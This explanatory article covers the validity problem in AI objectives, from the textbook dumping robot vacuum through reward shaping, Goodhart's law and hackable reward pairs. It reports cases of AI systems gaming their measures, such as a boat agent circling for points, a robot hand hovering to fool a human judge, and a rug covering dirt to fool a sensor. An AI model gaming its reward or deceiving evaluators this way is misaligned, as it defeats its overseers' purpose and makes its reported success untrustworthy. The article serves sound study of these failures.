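# The validity problem in AI objectives: meeting the measure without delivering the benefit

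## What validity means and where the robot vacuum example comes from

A robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up, and it can empty its own container. It scores highest by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again until the battery runs out, though the floor ends up no cleaner than after a single pass. A standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI) has carried versions of this example since 1995. It illustrates the validity problem, in which a system does exactly what its designers specified without delivering what they wanted.

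A system's *objective*, or performance measure, is the quantity that people use to score its success and that they build or train it to increase. The vacuum's objective is its point total. The *intended outcome*, or benefit, is what the designers or users wanted the system to bring about, in this case a clean floor. A *specification* is the written requirement the system must meet, which can be a logical formula, a reward, a suite of software tests or a plain instruction. The vacuum's specification names dirt collected, which is easier to count than the cleanliness its designers cared about. Dirt collected is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome.

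A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation, such as "if this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the next one". Designers of learning systems supply a *reward function*, which gives the system a number for each action, and the system tries to maximise the total. *Optimisation* is the search for the policy with the highest score, either by planning (working out consequences in advance) or by training (trying things many times and keeping what scored well). Only the score guides the search, so a thorough search will find dumping if dumping scores well.

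### Two questions about a system

The distinction between building a system to specification and building the right system entered the AI safety literature through *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The article first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015 and accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It divides the work of making AI robust into four areas. Security concerns tampering by outsiders, and control concerns people's ability to correct a running system. *Verification* means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). *Validity* means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences ("Did I build the right system?").

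Read strictly, that definition of validity is a little thin. A vacuum required only to leave the furniture undamaged could pass by sitting in its dock forever. But Russell and colleagues go on to ask whether a verified agent is also *beneficial*. In this fuller and more useful sense, validity means that a system that meets its specification also delivers the intended outcome.

The two questions come from software engineering. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits them to Barry Boehm, an engineer at the contractor TRW, in the form "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" It gives the date as 1984, the year of *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (Boehm, 1984), though Boehm had treated the same subject in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*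 (Boehm, 1979). Russell and colleagues changed the tense, replaced "product" with "system", and printed the questions without a credit beside them.

Boehm called the second activity "validation", and some AI researchers have gone back to that term. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) keeps both questions but calls the second one validation. It uses "validity" for how well a measurement tool measures what it is meant to measure, which measurement theorists call *construct validity*. Russell and Tegmark both sat on the planning committee, so the difference in terms doesn't reflect a rival school of thought. The two senses of "validity" are closely related, because a dirt counter is a poor measure of cleanliness and becomes a poor specification once somebody builds a machine to increase its count.

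### What a verification theorem covers

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification result as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Here φ (phi) stands for the designers' assumptions about the world, and ψ (psi) is the specification. A proof of φ → ψ doesn't establish that φ is true or that ψ is worth having. *tl;dr* (2024), an essay on AI and software engineering, makes the same point about ordinary programs, where a proof can show that the code agrees with the specification but not that the specification captures what the client meant.

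A verified system can therefore still fail. The simplest way is for the assumption φ to be false, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Suppose engineers prove that a vacuum which visits every square once will leave the whole floor clean, assuming that a clean square stays clean. If a dog comes in from the garden and dirties a square the vacuum has already cleaned, the floor will end up dirty even though the proof is correct.

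A subtler failure also starts from a false assumption φ, but the system meets its requirement and does harm by meeting it. Suppose the requirement is a bare floor and φ is that anything small on the floor is dirt. If an earring falls off a table, the vacuum sucks it up and leaves the floor bare, as required. If φ had been true, a bare floor would have been exactly what the owner wanted.

ψ can also be wrong in itself. Even if every assumption about the room holds, the vacuum can collect as much dirt as possible, exactly as proved, by dumping out its dirt and collecting it again. Russell and colleagues use the vacuum as their example of this error. They add that such mistakes are common throughout software verification, where people often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code. No straightforward proof can show that satisfying ψ is beneficial, because nobody has defined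 "beneficial" as a formula.

To fix a false φ, the engineers need to learn more about the room. That won't help if ψ is wrong, in which case they have to go back to what the owner wanted.

*Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1979), a survey of the field's practice, describes both kinds of failure in ordinary business software. The programmers of one order-processing system applied the structured methods of the day very well but put too little effort into settling what the system as a whole should be. The system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced, which makes it an example of a wrong ψ. Another well-structured system could not keep up in real time with its users' workload, which an early study of the workload would have revealed; this is closer to a false φ. Boehm also reports that the average project at one IBM software organisation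 went through a 25% change in requirements during development, so a specification can be right when it is signed and wrong on delivery. None of these cases involved learning or a search for a high score, so the validity problem is older than the AI systems that now make it pressing.

### From a footnote to a research problem

The vacuum example comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (1995). They suggest judging a vacuuming agent (an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that "you often get what you ask for". A clever enough agent could carry dirt into the house every morning, clean it up quickly and get a high score. They write that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than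 the weight of the dirt. That difficulty explains why someone would choose the worse measure.

An exercise in the same chapter nevertheless uses the bad measure. It awards 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up and deducts 1 point per action and 1,000 points if the agent turns itself off anywhere but home. The agent can only go forward, turn left, turn right, suck and turn off. It cannot fetch or drop dirt, so every piece it collects is removed from the floor and the measure does no harm. Adding either ability would make the measure harmful. Whether an objective is valid therefore depends on what the system can do as well as on how the objective is worded.

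A Lisp program for this exercise, *The Vacuum World*, contains a nice accident. According to the comment in the code, the agent gets 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up. The formula underneath multiplies 100 by the number of pieces the agent is currently holding. As long as the agent cannot drop anything, the two come to the same. With a dump action they would part company: by the comment, the agent would earn points for the same piece twice, and by the formula it would not. (Carrying in dirt from the garden would still work under both.)

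In a later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, the agent cleans up dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again, whereas in the earlier version the dirt came from outside. Russell and colleagues cite the 2010 edition for the dumping example. The warning has moved from the footnote into the main text, which drops the earlier "often" and says that with a rational agent, "what you ask for is what you get". Dumping the dirt is rational in the textbook's sense, because a rational agent selects whatever action it expects to score best given what it has perceived and what it knows.

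The revised chapter's remedy is to award a point for each clean square at each time step. It draws the general rule that designers should base the measure on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. The better measure still doesn't settle whether an agent should do a mediocre job all day or clean hard and take long breaks, since both can earn the same average score. The revised passage unfortunately omits the 1995 remark that a clean floor is harder to measure than a weight of dirt, and that difficulty is a large part of why people keep using proxies.

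The textbook used the vacuum to advise students on choosing a performance measure. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark treated it as an example of a more general problem, an error in ψ that could occur in any verified agent, and put that problem on a research agenda alongside concerns about self-driving cars, automated trading and autonomous weapons.

In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2020) keep the example of the vacuum that dumps dirt and set it beside two older warnings. One is from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, who urged people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The other is the legend of King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Most of the book assumes that designers can specify the measure correctly, as Russell and Norvig acknowledge.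 For cases where designers cannot, it points to agents that start out uncertain about the true measure and learn more about it over time.

### Failures that look similar

A vacuum that gets stuck under the sofa is incompetent because it scores badly on its own objective, and better hardware or more training will help. Making the vacuum that dumps dirt more competent does not help, because it is already good at earning points.

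A coding bug is a different kind of failure. Suppose the specification calls for a clean floor, but a programmer's mistake makes the robot skip every square along the left-hand wall. The system fails to meet its specification, and verification is the right way to catch the error. The distinction is less clear when the mistake is in the reward function itself. If the designers meant to reward clean squares but someone typed the wrong variable name, the program departs from the design document. The learning system still optimises the reward it receives, so the result looks like an invalid objective from the outside. Whether it counts as a bug or an invalid objective depends on whether one treats the design document or the code as the specification.

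A trained system can also learn a goal other than the one its designers rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the designers reward clean squares, a sound measure, but train the vacuum only in houses where the dirt lies by the front door. It may learn to scrub doorways. The textbook's definition of an agent allows this, since Russell and Norvig note that in some designs the agent contains no explicit statement of the performance measure. In a house with a filthy kitchen, this vacuum would scrub the doorway and score badly on the measure used to train it. The dumping vacuum would still score well in that house on its own training measure. A tester can therefore tell the two apart by running the system in new surroundings and scoring it again on the original objective.

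### Validity and reward hacking

*Reward hacking*, also known as *specification gaming*, means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Papers differ on whether the two terms mean exactly the same thing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses them as synonyms and adds that the agent is often optimising its objective exactly as specified. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses specification gaming for the general failure and reward hacking for a closely related one, with more emphasis on exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation machinery, such as the program that runs the tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses reward hacking for learning to exploit faulty rewards in training, and specification gaming for the corresponding behaviour in deployment.

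*AI Finds A Way* also sorts the cases by where the fault lies. In some cases, the reward is flawed and designers have to change it. In others, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a glitch or a missing rule, so designers have to fix the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together make up the task. In the vacuum example, one could blame either the point system or the dump action, since removing either would end the dumping.

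Validity is a property of the specification, while reward hacking is something a system does when the specification lacks validity. Every case of reward hacking therefore involves a validity gap, but a gap can exist without hacking, for example when the system is too weak to find it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues' formal work from 2022 with a similar distinction between reward hacking and the broader problem of misspecified rewards.

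A system can also fail to deliver the benefit without cheating. Suppose someone with asthma wants less dust in the air and asks for a clean floor. The vacuum cleans the floor thoroughly and never dumps anything, but it blows fine dust into the air through its exhaust. It did what its owner asked, and the request was wrong. An inspector looking for cheating would find none in its logs, and none in Boehm's order-processing system either.

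## The robot vacuum worked through with numbers

In a small version of the dumping vacuum example, a room starts with 10 units of dirt on the floor, and the robot has 100 steps. At each step it can suck up 1 unit, dump its whole container back on the floor, or wait. The container starts empty and has room for all 10 units, and no new dirt comes in.

The designers might score this robot in at least three ways. The *gross measure* is the number of units it sucks up. The *net measure* is that number minus the units it puts back. The *state measure* is the number of units on the floor at the end of each step, summed over the 100 steps. Each unit on the floor at the end of a step adds one *dirt-step* to the total, and a lower total is better.

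| Policy | Gross (units collected) | Net (collected minus returned) | Dirt-steps (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Clean, then stop | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Clean only in the last ten steps | 10 | 10 | 945 |
| Dump and re-collect | 91 | 1 | 504 |

A robot that starts cleaning at once leaves 9 units of dirt on the floor after the first step, 8 after the second and none after the tenth, which adds up to 45 dirt-steps. Waiting 90 steps before starting adds another 900. The looping robot takes 11 steps per lap, ten to suck up the dirt and one to dump it. It completes nine laps in 99 steps and picks up its ninety-first unit on step 100, the last. By then it has dumped 90 units back on the floor, so its net score is 1 and the other 9 units are still there.

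The loop scores about nine times as high on the gross measure as cleaning the room and stopping. No policy can score higher, so a robot that finds the loop has solved the problem its designers set. Suppose the robot dumps *d* times. It then has at most 100 − *d* steps left for sucking, and it can't collect more than 10(*d* + 1) units, because the room holds only 10 and each dump puts back at most 10. The limit is 90 units with eight dumps, 91 with nine, and 90 with ten. No other number of dumps does better, so 91 is the highest possible gross score.

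The net measure lowers the score of the loop in the table from 91 to 1, but it depends only on where the dirt is at the end. It therefore gives prompt cleaning the same score as cleaning in the last ten steps, which leaves the floor filthy for most of the time. It doesn't rule out looping, either. The robot could suck up 1 unit, dump it, run eight full laps and then spend the last ten steps cleaning up. That policy also collects 91 units, and because it ends with a full container, its net score is 10, the same as for cleaning without looping.

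Each of these policies has a different dirt-steps total. The robot can remove only one unit per step, so at least 9 units remain after the first step, at least 8 after the second, and so on, for a total of at least 45. A policy reaches 45 only if it sucks on each of the first ten steps and never dumps.

### How foresight makes the loop pay

Dumping earns nothing in itself, so a robot that considers only its next reward has no reason to dump. Designers set how much later rewards count with a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent is completely short-sighted at γ = 0 and weighs all future rewards equally at γ = 1. He adds that the designer has to choose γ, like the reward function, to suit the behaviour wanted.

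Under the gross measure, the first ten sucks are worth S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹, and a robot that then stops gets S in total. A robot that loops for ever earns the same ten points every 11 steps, and each round is worth γ¹¹ times the one before. Its total is S(1 + γ¹¹ + γ²² + …) = S/(1 − γ¹¹), which is 1/(1 − γ¹¹) times as much as it would get by stopping.

At γ = 0.5 the ratio is 1.0005, and a robot learning from noisy experience could easily miss such a small advantage. At γ = 0.9 the ratio is about 1.5, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 9.6. A designer could test this reward on a robot with a low γ, see a clean floor, raise γ so that the robot plans better, and end up with a robot that follows the loop, even though the reward hasn't changed. Lowering γ again would weaken the incentive to follow the loop, but also the incentive to do legitimate work that is rewarded later.

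### Fines for dumping

Another obvious repair is to keep the gross measure and subtract a penalty for each dump. Without discounting, each lap earns the robot 10 points minus the penalty, so dumping still raises its score if the penalty is below 10. With a penalty of 5, a robot that dumps eight times over the 100 steps collects 90 points and loses 40, for a total of 50. With a penalty of 9, it still ends up with 18, compared with 10 for cleaning once. The two policies tie at a penalty of 10, and cleaning once scores higher only when the penalty is above 10.

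Discounting lowers the threshold because the robot incurs the fine now and earns the points again later. A fine of about 5.9 is enough at γ = 0.9, but γ = 0.99 requires about 9.5. So a fine that works on one robot can fail on another that gives future points more weight.

The figure of 10 also depends on how much dirt the robot can put back and collect again. If the room and the container held 20 units, the penalty would have to be 20. A flat penalty would also discourage a robot from emptying its container into a proper bin if the software treated that the same as emptying it onto the floor. Subtracting 1 point for each unit returned to the floor avoids both problems and turns the gross measure into the net measure.

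### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of a bonus that a learner cannot exploit by repeating a loop of actions. The paper is about *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. One such bonus had already gone wrong in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper).

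Klassen reduces this to a toy problem in which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal gains 100. With an added bonus of 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Without discounting, enough round trips will outweigh the 100 points for reaching the goal. Murphy gives a football version, in which a player rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it, let go and touch it again.

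The remedy is to take back on the return trip whatever the bonus paid on the way out. A designer picks a *potential*, a function Φ (capital phi) that gives a number to every state *s* of the world, with higher numbers for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to a reward doesn't change which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

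The proof rests on a sum that collapses. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the potentials of the first four states the agent passes through. The discounted bonuses for its first three moves are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + (γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and leave only the two at the ends. This is a telescoping sum. After T moves the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy gets the same amount, so the bonus can't change which one is best. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, trace the name "potential" to physics, where the potential energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

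For the vacuum, let Φ be the number of units in the container. With γ = 1, each suck raises Φ by 1 and earns 1 point, and dumping a full container loses 10 points, which is the same as the net measure. With γ = 0.99, the first suck earns 0.99 points, the tenth earns 0.90, and the dump still loses 10. Discounted to the start of the lap, the ten sucks earn 9.04 points and the dump loses 9.04, so the lap earns a total of zero.

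The theorem guarantees only that no policy can raise its discounted total by going round a cycle. Single steps in a cycle can still earn a positive bonus, as ten of the eleven steps do in the vacuum's lap. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that it is therefore too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a cycle generates no shaping reward.

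Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the bonus for each step into the progress the agent makes, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a remainder, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). If Φ is negative, the remainder is positive even when the agent stands still. Suppose the vacuum's designers had set the potential to minus the number of units of dirt on the floor, which differs from the container count only by a constant. At γ = 0.99, the robot would earn 0.1 points for each step it waited beside 10 units. The guarantee would still hold, because a robot that waits for ever and one that cleans up at once both collect a discounted total of 10 points.

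Khabibullaev and Dandekar also ran 160 training runs on two small grid mazes, in which an agent with a limited view had to find a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. In 20 of the runs, they gave the agent a bonus for every move that brought it closer to the goal in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away. None of those agents learned the task, and almost every test ended in a loop. When they put the same distances into the potential-based form, agents on the easier maze reached the goal in 97% of their final tests.

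Agents trained with potential-based shaping also got stuck. When they had a narrower view and a potential based on the shortest path to the goal, three of ten runs on the easier maze ended in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without shaping did learn. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out earned more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8 points) than one that reached the goal (about 2.1), so the reward for standing still was a likely cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and they leave the cause unresolved. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, but the result suggests that a theorem about the best policy doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

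A more basic limit appears if the designers drop the original reward and train the vacuum on F alone, with the container count as the potential. Over an endless run, every policy then totals zero. A robot that cleans and stops earns 9.04 points, then loses 0.1 for every step it holds a full container, and those losses add up to 9.04. A robot that never moves also gets zero. For tasks that end, Bahrpeyma notes, the designer normally has to set the final potential to zero, which in the 100-step room would cancel the credit for the container's contents at the end. A clean room scores higher than a dirty one on the net measure only because the measure omits this cancellation.

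Shaping therefore preserves whatever behavior the original reward favors, good or bad. If the designers add F to the gross measure, the bonus adds up to zero over each lap, but the robot still collects its 10 gross points. Dumping remains the best policy, so someone still has to specify what the robot is for.

### Measuring the floor instead of the robot

The gross and net measures both count dirt passing through the robot, while dirt-steps count dirt lying in the room. Russell and Norvig's rule of measuring what one wants in the environment therefore favours dirt-steps. Someone who rewards sucking is rewarding their idea of how a hard-working vacuum behaves. The textbook's own measure is the reverse of dirt-steps, awarding a point for each clean square at each step. In a room of ten squares with one unit of dirt on each, cleaning and stopping scores 955 on this measure, while the loop scores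 496 if the robot dumps each unit back on its own square.

Dirt-steps are the best of the three measures because, in this room, the robot can get the best score only by doing what its owner wanted. They are also the hardest to collect because they require a survey of the floor at every step, which in practice a sensor would have to do.

A robot may be able to interfere with its sensor. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* sets up a room of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin, and lets the agent cover dirt with a rug. A cheap automated sensor counts the cells where it detects no dirt. Proper disposal means carrying the dirt to the bin one unit at a time, but laying a rug takes a single action and also improves the sensor reading. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot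 hand learning to grasp an object from human feedback. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so the person judging it thought it had a grip.

For a related reason, Russell and Norvig insist that the measure should cover states of the environment, not of the agent. If success depended on the agent's opinion of its performance, the agent could score perfectly by deluding itself. A dirt sensor falls between the two, since it measures the room but the robot can tamper with it.

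The vacuum can also move dirt out of the measured area. If it has a fourth action that sweeps 1 unit into the next room, ten sweeps produce the same 45 dirt-steps as ten sucks. If it can sweep 2 units at a time, it finishes in five steps with only 20 dirt-steps, so sweeping scores better than cleaning. The gross measure would have revealed this, because the robot collected nothing.

A measure can describe the environment and still miss the intended result. Krakovna and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. The reward followed the textbook's rule to the extent that it measured a real fact about the environment, but a fuller description would also have required the red block's top face to be above its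 bottom face and the block to be lined up with the blue one.

The textbook's puzzle about average cleanliness remains even when every reading is accurate. One robot removes six units of dirt immediately and leaves the other four permanently. Another does nothing for 37 steps and then cleans the whole room. Both total 415 dirt-steps. A family expecting guests at the end would prefer the second robot, and a family with a baby on the floor might well prefer the first. Russell and Norvig compare this to choosing between a life of highs and lows and a safe but dull one, or between an economy where everyone is moderately poor and one where some live in plenty and others are very poor. The designers could penalize each extra unit on the floor at the same time more heavily, or count only the final hour, but they would first have to know what the family wanted.

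### The loophole depends on the available actions

Removing the dump action lowers the highest gross score in the small room from 91 to 10. Gross and net scores are then always equal, and the loop disappears even though the objective's wording is unchanged. Prompt and late cleaning still receive the same score.

Russell and Norvig build this dependence into their definition of rational behaviour, which refers to the actions an agent can perform and to what it knows and perceives. They therefore advise designers to specify the measure together with the environment, the sensors and the actuators (the parts an agent acts with). In their two-square example, the vacuum can only move left, move right or suck. If it earns a point for each clean square at each step, an agent that sucks up any dirt it finds and otherwise moves to the other square does as well as any agent could. If each move also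 loses a point, the same agent does badly because it keeps moving between two clean squares.

In the 1997 teaching code *The Vacuum World*, the robot earns points for dirt "vacuumed up" under the rule in the comment, but the program counts the dirt it holds. The difference is hidden because the code has no dump action. If someone added one and ran the 100-step loop from the table, the robot would score 9,100 points under the comment's rule and 100 under the program's, before any deduction for steps. The program's count is the same as the net measure, so a robot that looped and then finished with a full container would still score 1,000, tying with one that cleaned once and shut off. The exercise also subtracts one point per step, which breaks the tie in favour of the second robot.

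### A boat that raced in circles

A loop of this kind occurred in a real training run. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards its points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

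The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally. The boat needed no equivalent of the vacuum's dump action, because the targets reappeared without it using a move.

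Krakovna and colleagues attribute the circling to a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed which policy was best. That explains the loop, since the boat gained points for each target and lost none when the target came back. But by OpenAI's description, the score came from the targets, with no separate reward for finishing. Making the points potential-based would have meant that circling earned nothing overall, but it would also have left the boat with no incentive to race, so the researchers would have had to add a reward for finishing.

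## Why a measure stops tracking benefit once it is optimised

A correlation between a measure and a benefit describes how people or machines behaved when someone checked it. Searching for the highest score changes that behaviour, and the correlation may not hold afterwards. Among people trying to finish a CoastRunners race, a high score may well go with fast progress. The dirt a vacuum collects correlates perfectly with the dirt removed from the floor, as long as no vacuum dumps any back out.

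### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Management scholars and economists studied the problem in people first. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), Steven Kerr collected cases of organisations that reward one thing and want another. Universities hope their professors will teach well but promote them for publishing research. An orphanage exists to find homes for children, but its director's budget and staff grow with the number of children who stay. The people in these cases are acting reasonably, since they do what the rewards make worthwhile.

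In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), the economist George Baker worked out how much employers lose when a performance measure doesn't match the value they want. He found that a measure is useful to the extent that a worker's effort moves it in the same direction as that value.

Suppose an agency pays a human cleaner for each unit of dirt collected. The cleaner can put effort into fresh cleaning or into recycling, which means tipping dirt out and collecting it again. A unit of effort on fresh cleaning adds 1 to the benefit and a unit on recycling adds nothing, so the benefit vector is (1, 0). A unit of either adds 1 to the dirt count, so the measure vector is (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1/√2, or about 0.71, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they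 are at right angles.

Each extra unit of effort also tires the cleaner more than the last. Let *e* units of effort on either activity cost the cleaner *e*²/2. At a pay rate of *p* per unit of dirt, the cleaner adds effort to each activity until the next bit costs as much as it earns, so *e* = *p* for both. Half of the paid effort goes into recycling. The benefit is *p* and the total cost of effort is *p*², so the best pay rate is ½, for a net gain of ¼. If the agency could pay for fresh cleaning alone, the net gain would be ½. The dirt count therefore achieves half the net gain of a perfect measure, and half is the square of 0.71. In Baker's model, this share is always the square of the cosine, provided the worker doesn't mind risk.

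Before the agency started paying by the unit, the cleaner had no reason to recycle dirt, so dirt collected and fresh cleaning would have had a correlation of 1 in the records from that time. The cosine of 0.71 describes the effect of extra effort, which nobody could learn from those records. The robot in the small room does even worse than the human cleaner. It never tires and soon runs out of fresh dirt, so 81 of the 91 units it collects are recycled.

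Designers can compute the cosine only over activities they have thought of. A team that never considered dumping would list only fresh cleaning and get a cosine of 1.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

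*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four mechanisms. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score partly means picking noise that happened to raise the score. Suppose an owner tries 50 settings on a vacuum, one per evening, and keeps the one that collected the most dirt. Its lead will come partly from the setting and partly from the children having eaten crackers on the rug that evening.

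*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much noise inflates the best score. If the measure is the sum of the goal X and noise Z, and the two are independent and normally distributed, then on average only a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the top-scoring option's lead is real. If the noise varies as much as the goal, half the lead disappears. A higher score still means a better option on average, so whoever chooses the top scorer is disappointed but no worse off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

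That reassurance depends on very large errors being rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often huge errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Suppose the vacuum's scale jams once in a thousand runs and reads ten kilos. The run with the highest reading out of ten thousand will almost certainly be a jam, and the setting used in that run will be no better than average.

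*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. If a vacuum cleaner is scored by the weight of what it collects, stronger suction at first collects more dirt and leaves a cleaner carpet. At very high power, the vacuum also pulls out the carpet's fibres, adding to the weight while damaging the carpet.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. A manufacturer might notice that robot vacuums that return to their docks tend to belong to people with clean floors, because tidy people keep the path to the dock clear and wipe their feet. If the manufacturer rewards docking, the vacuums will dock more often without making the floors any cleaner.

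In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims games the measure. For example, a teenager whose parents pay by the weight of the vacuum's container may add garden soil to it. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to a trained policy that manipulates its own measure. A robot would do this if it laid a rug over the dirt to fool a sensor.

The dumping loop is extremal because nobody saw any dumping while the dirt count was tracking cleanliness. It is also adversarial if one thinks of the robot as having an aim of its own. It is not regressional, so more data from ordinary vacuuming wouldn't help. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they consider Goodhart's law especially critical for AI.

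### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse. Write J₁(π) for the total that a policy π can expect to earn on one reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected total on another. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

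J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the score on one reward and lowers it on the other. A switch that leaves either score unchanged doesn't violate this condition.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

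That robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxies are safe over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. Over that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same score.

The small room with 10 units of dirt shows how randomness can make two measures hackable. Suppose a robot can do nothing, clean at once, or clean in the last ten steps. Its net scores are 0, 10 and 10, and its dirt-steps are 1,000, 45 and 945. The two cleaning policies tie on net score despite a large difference in dirt-steps, but the measures never rank any two of the three policies in opposite orders. Now suppose the robot can also toss a coin at the start, and clean at once on heads or do nothing on tails. On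 average, this policy gets a net score of 5 and 522.5 dirt-steps. Late cleaning beats it on net score, by 10 to 5, but does much worse on dirt-steps, with 945 against 522.5. The measures are now hackable because they rank these two policies in opposite orders.

A similar argument proves the result for policies that can remember a coin toss. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. Suppose the robot follows the best policy with probability λ (lambda) and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both scores rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy π therefore scores the same as this mixture at some λ = α on the first reward and some λ = β on the second. If α and β differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards would be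 hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Policies that react only to the current state can't store the result of a coin toss, and the proof for them is harder. It uses the fact that a policy's score is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The theorem also covers many smaller sets of policies, including the set of all policies that score within some margin of the best, so designers can't avoid its conclusion by assuming that training will find a good policy.

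Two reward functions can rank policies identically even if their individual rewards differ, as they do after potential-based shaping. This is little help to someone who needs a proxy because the intended outcome is hard to write down.

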